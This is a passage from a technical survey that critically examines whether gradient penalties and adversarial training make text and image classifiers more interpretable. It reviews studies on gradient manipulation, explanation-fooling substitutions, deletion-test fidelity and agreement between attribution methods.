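A network that maps every text to the same vector is perfectly robust. Its gradients and curvature are zero, but its representation encodes nothing to name or decode. A defender of the inference can reply that such a network is useless and that the second premise was meant to cover only accurate models.

Requiring accuracy rules out a completely constant representation but allows a partly constant one. A sentiment classifier rarely needs information about verb tense. A penalty on the sensitivity of its hidden states could remove this information without reducing accuracy, making tense harder to decode.

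The rotation of hidden states described in the first section changes no predictions, and it leaves the length of the gradient unchanged too. If a rotation matrix $Q$ turns the hidden state $h$ into $Qh$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the new state is the old gradient, rotated:

$$\nabla_{Qh}L=Q\,\nabla_hL,\qquad\lVert Q\,\nabla_hL\rVert=\lVert\nabla_hL\rVert.$$

Suppose the first of two dimensions responds to money and the second to music, and the gradient is $(3,4)$. Rotating by 45 degrees turns it into $(-0.71,4.95)$, whose length is still 5. Each new dimension mixes money and music equally, so neither has a simple name. The gradient with respect to the input words stays the same, and so does the Frobenius norm of the hidden state's Jacobian. A penalty on any of these quantities therefore has the same value whether or not the network's dimensions are nameable.

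JacHess is a partial exception because it adds up the Hessian norms of separate dimensions without squaring them. If one of two dimensions has a Hessian norm of 1 and the other has no curvature, the total is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, each has a norm of 0.71 and the total is 1.41. The method therefore slightly favours axes that concentrate curvature in a few dimensions, but there is no reason to expect people to find those dimensions easier to name.

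The rest of the network may favour particular axes even when the penalty does not. A ReLU layer sets negative coordinates to zero, so it turns $(3,-4)$ into $(3,0)$. If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate it back afterwards, the result is $(3.5,-3.5)$. Rotating the input to such a layer therefore changes what the network computes, and training may align features with the layer's axes.

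Similarly, each dimension of the sentence representation in Li, Cohn and Baldwin's convolutional network comes from one filter, so a researcher can list the phrases that produce high values and look for a theme. If the dimensions can be named this way, that would be because of the architecture, and the researcher can check for it with or without the penalty.

Rotation also leaves much of interpretability intact, because linear probes and sparse autoencoders can adapt to it, and intervening along a rotated direction has the same effect as before. The argument refutes only the claim that robustness, or a small gradient penalty, ensures nameable dimensions. Bereska and colleagues likewise list rotation as one reason a neuron can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition.

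A model can also be interpretable without being robust. For example, a classifier might add 8 points for "excellent", subtract 5 for "dull" and ignore every other word. It would give "An excellent cast in a dull film" a score of 3, which a logistic function turns into a 95% probability of a positive review. This calculation is easy to follow, but replacing "excellent" with "superb", which the classifier ignores, lowers the score to −5 and the probability to 0.7%.

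This classifier is fragile because it has large weights and a short word list. Overlapping features are not the cause, since each word has its own dimension. The example shows that good interpretability is not evidence of robustness, but it does not contradict the second premise, which infers interpretability from robustness.

### The same predictions with different explanations

Word-importance scores often use the gradient of a logit, the raw score for a label before the softmax. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021), Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that one can change these gradients without changing any prediction. Add the same function $g(x)$ to the logit $z_i$ of every label:

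$$\frac{e^{z_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad\nabla(z_i+g)=\nabla z_i+\nabla g.$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because the factor $e^g$ cancels, but it adds $\nabla g$ to each logit's gradient. For example, if each word is treated as a single number, the logit for "positive" might have a derivative of 2 with respect to "wonderful" and 0 with respect to "film". Adding a $g$ with derivatives of −2 and 5 changes these to 0 and 5. An explanation based on this gradient would now attribute the prediction entirely to "film", although the model makes the same predictions on every text.

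The gradient of the loss does not have this problem. For a text with the correct label $y$, the loss is

$$L=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Adding $g$ to every logit lowers the first term by $g$ and raises the second by $g$, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore doesn't limit $g$, and a model can have a small penalty but misleading logit gradients. Penalising the Jacobian of the logits, as one of the methods in Jukić's comparison does, would discourage a steep $g$. A simpler remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, or the log-probability of a label, since $g$ cancels in both.

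Gradients can mislead even without a shift shared by all logits. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang and colleagues merged a text model with a second network, the "Facade", which they trained to have large gradients on irrelevant words. The merged model made nearly the same predictions as the original, but words such as "the" and "of" appeared highly important in its saliency maps. They showed this for text classification, natural language inference and question answering.

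A small but steep function can have this effect. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 1. A gradient penalty would discourage such an addition, at least at the training texts, and a curvature penalty would discourage it more, because the second derivative can reach 100. These penalties may therefore protect somewhat against this kind of manipulation. But the experiment also shows that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar gradients.

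An attacker can also leave the model alone and change the text. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, wrote an algorithm that looks for word substitutions that change an explanation but keep the predicted label:

1. Mask each word in turn and measure how much the word-importance scores change.
2. Starting with the words that changed them most, look up 15 possible synonyms for each, keeping only those with the same part of speech.
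3. Choose the substitute that changes the explanation most, provided the label stays the same.
4. Continue until the replaced words reach a set share of the text.

The algorithm needs only the model's outputs and explanations, not its weights or architecture. They tried it on five datasets and six types of model, including BERT and RoBERTa, and explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients or attention weights. For every combination, it lowered the correlation between the original and new explanation scores much more than random substitutions did. In one film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation to 0.18, although the model's confidence in the label stayed the same.

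Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations are unfaithful. This assumes that a model which gives the same answer to two similar texts must have reached it in the same way. But the model may rely on different words in the new text, in which case an accurate explanation should change too. Some of the substitutions also alter the meaning, so different scores for the new text are not necessarily a mistake. For example, in a news story about an American military base, the algorithm replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton".

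The results do show that a stable label does not imply a stable explanation. Low curvature would help to some extent because it limits how much the gradient can change:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le b\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

With $b=1$ and a substitution that moves the input by 2, the gradient can change by a vector of length 2. If the original gradient has length 0.1, a change that large can reverse the ranking of the words. Shrinking all gradients by the same factor would not help, because neither the ranking nor the correlation depends on their scale. Explanations become more stable only if curvature falls faster than the gradients do.

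### Which claims the arguments affect

None of the arguments shows that lower sensitivity makes properties easier to decode or makes a model more likely to use what it encodes. The arguments for inferring interpretability from robustness concern faithfulness and nameability, and both depend on conditions that a gradient penalty does not guarantee.

| Argument | Nameability | Decodability | Causal use | Faithfulness |
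|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature bound | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Supports it for small steps, if curvature is low throughout the region |
| Gradients along the manifold | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Makes gradients more plausible, not necessarily more faithful |
| Less superposition | Supports it, if robust training reduces overlap | Counts against it if the model discards features | The model can no longer use discarded features | Not affected |
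| Constant representation | Nothing to name | Nothing to decode | Nothing to use | Trivial, since no word has any effect |
| Rotation | Refutes it for single dimensions, not for directions | Linear probes do equally well | The same effects occur along rotated directions | Unchanged for input words |
| Word list | Present without robustness | Present without robustness | Present without robustness | Present without robustness |
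| Function added to all logits | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Counts against logit gradients, not loss gradients |
| Manipulated gradients (Wang and colleagues) | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Counts against gradient explanations even when predictions are nearly the same |
| Word substitutions (Ivankay and colleagues) | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Shows that explanations are unstable, which is weaker evidence that they are unfaithful |

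## What experiments on regularised and adversarially trained models found

The idea that a gradient penalty makes a model more interpretable comes mainly from work on images, where researchers can display the gradient as a picture. At first they judged interpretability largely by how these pictures looked. Later they scored explanations numerically, for both images and text, and the results depend heavily on the network, the dataset and the measure.

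### Altered digits that people also misread

Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that smoother gradients would make a network harder to attack and easier to interpret. An attack follows the network's gradient, so the altered image shows which changes make the network classify a 0 as an 8. If the network has learned something sensible about digits, people should also see an 8.

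They tested this in a pilot study with 11 people, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). They altered images until each of three networks mistook them for a chosen target digit. One network was trained normally, one with a gradient penalty, and one with distillation, a defence in which a network learns from the output probabilities of an earlier copy. Each participant saw 30 altered images without the original labels. For each image, they either gave the two answers they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely give or said that no digit was plausible.

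| Network | MNIST: people chose the target first | SVHN: people chose the target first | MNIST: reasonable mistake | SVHN: reasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

The penalised network did best in every column, but the samples are small. Eleven people each judged 30 images, giving 330 answers, or about 55 for each combination of network and dataset. The 16.4% therefore corresponds to about nine answers and the 2.0% to one. Ross and Doshi-Velez report p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the penalised and ordinary networks, so neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

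The design may also favour the penalised network. A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant named the target or found no digit plausible, so an image altered beyond recognition counted in the network's favour. Fooling a network that resists attack usually takes larger alterations, which people are more likely to notice. Showing people images altered by the same amount for every network would separate this effect from any difference in what the networks had learned.

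The participants also never had to predict or explain a network's answer to an ordinary image, so the study is evidence about how convincing the altered images were, and only indirect evidence about whether people understood the network. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradients themselves by eye. They displayed examples and reported that the penalty made gradients much clearer and adversarial training made them only slightly clearer, but wrote that they "cannot make any quantitative claims".

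Some later work treats this observation as settled. In *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) say that the earlier penalty makes predictions more interpretable, but object that it smooths all gradients alike, including those that show how the network responds to small changes. They combine a penalty on the Jacobian with a second term based on importance maps, and claim both better defence against adversarial attacks and high interpretability.

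### Why a robust gradient can look like the image

Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found clearer gradients after adversarial training than Ross and Doshi-Velez had. The gradients of their adversarially trained networks lined up with the parts of an image that people consider important. They suggested that a network that withstands small changes to an image has to rely on features those changes cannot disturb. Such changes do not fool people either, so the network and human vision may use similar features.

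Etmann and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical reason for linear models. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of $w\cdot x$. The gradient is $w$ for every image, and the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest point where the label changes is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,w)|.$$

For an image of a given length, the larger the distance, the more closely the gradient points along the image or directly away from it. With $x=(3,4)$, a gradient along $(1,0)$ gives a distance of 3, and a gradient along $(3,4)$ gives 5, the maximum. The second gradient looks exactly like the input when displayed as a picture.

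That resemblance is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the gradient that looks like the data is no more faithful than the one that does not. The same calculation can be done on a text's word vectors, but even a gradient that points along the vector for "loan" is a list of several hundred numbers, so displaying it does not help readers.

### Training for readable gradients

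If readable gradients and robustness really go together, training for one might produce the other. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse of the usual inference by training networks to have readable gradients and then attacking them. Their training loss was

$$L-\lambda_d\cos\bigl(\nabla_x z_y,\,I(x)\bigr)+\lambda_m\lVert\nabla_x z_y\rVert,$$

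where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label and $I(x)$ is a target importance map for the image. The cosine term rewards a gradient that matches the map, and the last term keeps the gradient short. To make the targets, they took gradients from an adversarially trained network, averaged them over 50 noisy copies of each image, and set weak values to zero.

They also tried using maps from an ordinary network as targets, and the robust network's maps with all the pixels randomly shuffled, which kept the same values but destroyed any visible pattern. The table shows accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.20 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

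| Training | MNIST, original | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 9.3% | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on the whole Jacobian | 98.1% | 60.6% | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Scrambled maps | 97.3% | 54.4% | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 98.0% | 56.0% | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Maps from a robust network | 98.2% | 66.9% | 85.7% | 46.6% |
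| Adversarial training (source of the robust maps) | 99.4% | 73.0% | 90.3% | 59.4% |

On MNIST, scrambled maps produced 45 of the 58 points gained with the robust network's maps. Scrambled maps are unreadable, so most of the gain probably comes from keeping the gradient small. The unscrambled maps still added 13 points on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty had even smaller gradients than those trained with the maps but withstood attacks less well, so the gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

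Noack and colleagues conclude that readable gradients are a crucial factor in robustness. But their most readable gradient maps came from a network that was already robust, and a network trained to match them may just copy the robust network's sensitivities. They reply that maps averaged over noisy copies of the input are easier to read. Training on the robust network's averaged maps improved robustness more than training on its plain gradients, by 3 points on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. However, averaged maps from an ordinary network did about as well as scrambled ones, so the source of the map mattered more than the averaging. Maps drawn by people would be a cleaner test, because they would be readable without carrying over another network's robustness.

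### Scoring the explanations of robust image models

Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) complained in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* that earlier studies mostly used small images and supported their claims with a few example maps. They instead used full-size photographs from ten categories and scored each network's explanations numerically.

They also proposed a new penalty, based on the idea that stability under random noise matters more for interpretability than stability under the worst possible change. Their formula divides by each neuron's average activation and later multiplies by it again, so it simplifies to

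$$\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|a_{ij}(x+\delta)-a_{ij}(x)|}{\varepsilon},\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert=\varepsilon.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $i$, which has $n_i$ neurons, and $\delta$ is a random step. For a very small $\varepsilon$, this measures the average slope of every neuron in random directions. It therefore closely resembles a gradient penalty on the inner layers and has the same weakness as JacHess, because rescaling a layer can lower its value without changing the output.

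The explanations were pixel scores from integrated gradients. The two faithfulness measures were correlations between these scores and the effects of removing pixels. A value of 1 would mean that the scores predicted the effects perfectly, and 0 that they did not predict them at all.

| Network and training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attacked | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate |
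|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10, ordinary | 97% | 0% | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| PreResNet10, Jacobian penalty | 90% | 47% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| PreResNet10, noise penalty | 90% | 49% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| PreResNet10, adversarial training | 79% | 58% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 96% | 2% | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| VGG19, Jacobian penalty | 93% | 15% | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| VGG19, noise penalty | 93% | 13% | −0.01 | −0.08 |
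| VGG19, adversarial training | 94% | 42% | −0.03 | −0.22 |

Every kind of robust training raised both faithfulness scores for PreResNet10. Adversarial training produced by far the most robust VGG19 network, but also the one with the lowest scores. No VGG19 model scored above zero, so there was little faithfulness to compare. Robustness alone did not determine the score for PreResNet10. The networks trained with the Jacobian penalty and the noise penalty had the same accuracy on original images and almost the same accuracy under attack, but their faithfulness estimates were 0.15 and 0.46, respectively.

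Moshe and colleagues nevertheless conclude "with sufficient certainty" that robust models are more interpretable. Their evidence is stronger on two other criteria. In both networks, robust training made explanations vary less between similar images and concentrated them on fewer pixels. An explanation can meet both criteria and still be wrong. The larger gains in estimated faithfulness also came with lower accuracy. When they increased the weight of the noise penalty from 60 to 1,000, the faithfulness estimate for PreResNet10 rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and accuracy fell from 93% to 78%.

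### Adversarial training and deletion tests on text

Researchers cannot check a text's gradient by looking at it, so experiments on text compare word-importance scores instead. These experiments therefore provide evidence only about whether explanations are faithful or stable.

In small experiments in 2021, Yoo and Qi found that faithfulness scores appeared to rise after adversarial training. Crothers and colleagues then ran a larger study of both models on four datasets: the film reviews and Wikipedia comments described earlier, tweets about climate change, and Civil Comments, a second set of online comments labelled for toxicity. For each pairing of model and dataset, they trained four classifiers, each against a different attack that alters words or characters, for a total of 32. Half the texts in each training set were original and half were altered.

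The table shows fidelity on unaltered text, as a percentage. Fidelity is higher when fewer of the most important words have to be masked to change the label.

| Dataset and model | Before adversarial training | After, lowest to highest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), BERT | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), RoBERTa | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Climate tweets, BERT | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 |
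| Climate tweets, RoBERTa | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments, BERT | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 |
| Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments, BERT | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 |
| Civil Comments, RoBERTa | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues saw no consistent effect across datasets, but in their figures fidelity rose for all 16 classifiers trained on the two toxicity datasets, mostly by a large amount. For the 16 trained on film reviews and climate tweets, it changed by less than four points and fell slightly more often than it rose. Each score comes from about 200 texts, so changes that small could easily be due to chance.

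The large gains do not look like gains in interpretability. A fidelity of 5.0 means that the researchers had to mask 95% of the words, on average, before the label changed, while at 86.9 they had to mask only 13%. As noted earlier, deleting words seldom makes an inoffensive comment toxic, so if most of Civil Comments is inoffensive too, the higher score mainly reflects new mistakes.

After RoBERTa was trained on Civil Comments to resist HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its changes, its fidelity was 86.9 on ordinary comments and 1.0 on comments altered by HotFlip. The same classifier produced both scores, so its interpretability can hardly explain the difference. The classifier may have learned to label strange-looking text as toxic, though the study does not test this. Masking would then quickly change the label of inoffensive comments to "toxic", but altered toxic comments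 would keep the label they already had.

### Why deletion tests cannot rank models

The case against comparing models by masking does not depend on adversarial training. A text whose label never changes has a fidelity of zero. Let $q$ be the share of such texts and $m$ the average fidelity on the others. The overall score is then

$$\text{fidelity}=(1-q)\,m.$$

On the Wikipedia comments, $q$ was 86% for RoBERTa and 9% for BERT, so RoBERTa could not have scored above 14 even with perfect explanations. The reported scores were 11.8 for RoBERTa and 30.4 for BERT. Dividing each by $1-q$ gives the average over texts whose label changed, which is about 84 for RoBERTa and 33 for BERT. This reverses the overall ranking, which therefore depends heavily on how often the label changes. The two averages cover different texts, however, so they do not show that RoBERTa is more interpretable.

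Crothers and colleagues add that masking a word can amount to an adversarial attack. A BERT classifier labelled a report about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did masking "vote", although the report was still about world news in both cases. The changed label raises the classifier's fidelity score in a deletion test but counts as an error in a robustness test. A classifier that used evidence from the whole report would keep the right label and get a lower fidelity score.

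They therefore call the quantity "sensitivity to iterative masking". Their warning against using it to rank models also applies to comparing a model before and after robust training, since those are two different models. A rise in fidelity may mean that the explanations improved, that the model now relies on fewer words, or that it reacts differently to masks.

### The same label for the same reasons

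Chen and Ji (2022) argue in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* that a robust model should give two similar texts the same label for the same reasons, and that ordinary adversarial training checks only the label. In one of their examples, an adversarially trained LSTM labelled both "jacquot's tosca is a treat" and an altered version ending in "cure" as positive. The most important word for its prediction was "treat" in the original but "is" in the altered version.

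Their method, FLAT, gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary an importance score $\phi_w$ between 0 and 1. During training, the score is the probability that the classifier sees the word at all. Afterwards, FLAT multiplies the word's vector by the score. When an attack replaces "fantastic" with "marvelous", an extra term in the loss pushes their scores together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\sum_{(w,w')}|\phi_w-\phi_{w'}|.$$

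The first term rewards correct labels on both original and altered texts, and the sum runs over replaced words and their substitutes. For example, if $\phi=0.9$ for "fantastic" and $\phi=0.3$ for "marvelous", the pair adds $0.6\gamma$ to the loss, which training can reduce by raising the lower score.

Chen and Ji tested four networks (an LSTM, a convolutional network, BERT and the similar DeBERTa) on four datasets against two attacks that substitute synonyms, for 32 settings in total. They measured accuracy under attack and explanation consistency, which is the rank correlation between a text's integrated gradients scores and those of its altered version. They compared ordinary training with FLAT and with plain adversarial training, which only adds altered texts to the training data. The table shows the number of settings in which each method did better or worse than ordinary training.

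| Method and measure | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, accuracy under attack | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain adversarial training, explanation consistency | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| FLAT, accuracy under attack | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| FLAT, explanation consistency | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Plain adversarial training made every classifier more robust, but it was nearly as likely to make explanations less consistent as more consistent. Consistency mostly rose for the LSTM and the convolutional network, but for BERT and DeBERTa it fell in 9 of 16 settings and rose in only 4. The clearest case was BERT on news articles under the TextFooler attack. Adversarial training raised its accuracy from 12% to 31% but lowered the correlation from 0.39 to 0.25, while FLAT reached 32% and 0.45. Many of the other changes are only a few hundredths, so the exact counts mean little, but they don't support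 the idea that stable labels automatically bring stable explanations.

FLAT's gain in consistency comes largely from training for it directly. FLAT trains a word and its substitute to have similar scores, then builds those scores into the word vectors that the explanation method examines. This may also be a good way to defend a classifier, since FLAT beat plain adversarial training under attack in all 32 settings.

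Consistency is also different from faithfulness. An explanation that changes when the text is altered can still be faithful, because the classifier may really use different words in the altered text, as with Ivankay and colleagues' substitutions. Chen and Ji treat changed explanations as evidence of a vulnerable model and do not examine whether integrated gradients describes the model accurately. They define robustness to include consistent explanations, so a robust model is interpretable in that sense by definition, but a small gradient or a stable label is then not enough to show that a model is robust.

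### A gradient penalty tested on text explanations

The most favourable evidence from text comes from *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023), which applied a training method called REGEX to BERT. REGEX penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input word vectors, whereas Li, Cohn and Baldwin penalised the gradient at the last hidden layer. It also uses virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small step in the word vectors that most changes the predicted probabilities and penalises that change in the probabilities.

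A further part of REGEX, explanation-guided training, uses importance scores while the classifier is still learning:

1. Calculate each word's importance with integrated gradients.
2. Mask the least important words. Between 15% and 20% worked best.
3. Train the classifier's attention weights to resemble the importance scores, on both the full text and the masked one.

Li, He and colleagues measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaled so that higher is better for both. They also trained versions without the explanation part or without the robustness part, which lets us compare what each part contributes. The next table gives results on film reviews for two importance methods. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and traces the differences back to the words.

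| Training on film reviews | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Explanation part only | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Robustness part only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Full REGEX | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The robustness part accounts for most of the improvement. By itself it raised every score by at least 0.15, while the explanation part by itself left sufficiency almost unchanged and lowered comprehensiveness. This supports a link between robustness and scores of this kind. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the gradient penalty from that of virtual adversarial training, because it adds or removes both together.

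These are still deletion tests on different models, so the objection from Crothers and colleagues applies. The null comparison is again to score the words at random. If random scores improve as much as real ones, the improvement comes from a change in how the classifier reacts to missing words. The table below gives results for ordinary training, then for full REGEX, on film reviews and Amazon reviews of musical instruments.

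| Dataset and importance method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random scores | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.26 → 0.43 |
| Film reviews, DeepLIFT | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| Instrument reviews, random scores | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.16 |
| Instrument reviews, integrated gradients | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
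| Instrument reviews, DeepLIFT | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.29 → 0.56 |

On film reviews, the real scores improved far more than the random ones. On instrument reviews, sufficiency for integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but sufficiency for random scores also more than tripled. The lead of integrated gradients over random scoring grew only from 0.01 to 0.06, and its lead in comprehensiveness stayed at 0.03. Reporting only the rise in sufficiency would therefore credit the explanation with an improvement that came mostly from the classifier's new tolerance for missing words.

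DeepLIFT passes this check on both datasets. On instrument reviews, its lead over random scores rose from 0.05 to 0.30 for sufficiency and from 0.03 to 0.40 for comprehensiveness. Subtracting the random result makes it harder to dismiss the whole improvement as a reaction to masks, but it does not make the two classifiers fully comparable, because they may also respond differently to the words DeepLIFT selects. The pattern also fits the curvature argument poorly. If smoother outputs were the reason for the gains, we would expect integrated gradients to benefit at least as much as the other methods, but on instrument reviews it hardly benefited.

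REGEX also did well on a version of the test that Zafar and colleagues had applied to gradient scores. Li, He and colleagues trained four classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the quarter of words ranked highest by scaled attention in each. The average overlap across the six pairs rose from 0.36 with ordinary training to 0.49 with REGEX. The average overlap with a classifier whose final layers had random weights stayed at about 0.20. REGEX thus made the explanations less dependent on the random seed while keeping them sensitive to what the classifier had learned. However, about half of the important words still differed between equally good classifiers.

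The researchers also trained new classifiers only on the most important words. When DeepLIFT chose 10% of the words in each Yelp review, the new classifier's macro F1, a measure that weights all classes equally, was 97.1 with words chosen using the REGEX model and 93.6 with words chosen using the ordinary model. With attention weights instead of DeepLIFT, the ordinary model's words gave the higher score, 90.4 against 87.1 for REGEX. A high score shows that the selected words contain enough information for a new classifier, but not that the original classifier relied on them.

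### When importance methods agree

Besides using deletion tests, researchers can judge word-importance scores by checking whether several methods agree. The reasoning is that if the methods rank the words of one prediction differently, at least some of them must be wrong. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, examined whether changes in training could increase this agreement. They targeted entanglement, in which the hidden states of different words in a text become very similar, rather than using gradient penalties.

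Entanglement is a problem for explanations because each hidden state may describe the whole sentence more than its own word. A large weight on the position of "film" then does not show that the word "film" mattered. Jukić and colleagues tried two penalties against it, conicity and tying:

$$\text{conicity}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\cos(h_i,\bar h),\qquad\text{tying}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i-e_i\rVert^2.$$

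Here $h_i$ is the hidden state of word $i$, $\bar h$ is the average hidden state of the text, $e_i$ is the word's input vector and $T$ is the number of words. If a text has only two hidden states and they are identical, its conicity is 1. If they are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the average is $(0.5,0.5)$ and the conicity is 0.71. Tying instead keeps each hidden state close to its word's input vector.

They measured agreement among four methods (DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and a variant of each based on SHAP) using Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, and Pearson's $r$, which compares the scores themselves. They argue for Pearson's $r$ with a made-up review, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives the first six words scores from 0.01 to 0.06, another gives them the same scores in reverse order, and both score "great" far higher. Pearson's $r$ is 0.99 because the methods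 agree on the one important word, but tau is −0.43 because the order of the six unimportant words is reversed.

The table shows average agreement for an LSTM with attention.

| Dataset | Pearson: ordinary | Pearson: conicity | Pearson: tying | Kendall: ordinary | Kendall: conicity | Kendall: tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
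| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Tying increased agreement on every dataset, under every correlation measure used. Conicity usually did too, but on IMDB it lowered Pearson's $r$ and raised tau, while on the dataset of subjective and objective sentences it raised $r$ and lowered tau. In those two cases, whether training improved the explanations depends on which correlation measure one uses. One word with a very high score can dominate Pearson's $r$, so two methods that both give "great" a very high score can correlate strongly even if they disagree about every other word.

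Agreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to accuracy. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant correlated at 1.00 on every dataset, so their agreement does not independently confirm either method. That pair is one of six in the SST average of 0.65, which falls to 0.58 without it. Methods that measure different things can also disagree without any of them being wrong, as the scores for "Very good" did earlier.

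The penalties may increase agreement between importance methods by making the model simpler. If tying were perfect, every hidden state would equal its word's input vector and the LSTM would add no context. The methods have less room to differ when words do not interact. Jukić and colleagues limited this effect by choosing the strongest penalty that kept the validation score within three points of the ordinary model's, and test performance was generally similar. But their datasets are classification tasks in which a few words often determine the answer. In a task that depends on context, a penalty strong enough to make the methods agree could leave "bank" with nearly the same vector whether the sentence was about a lender or a river.
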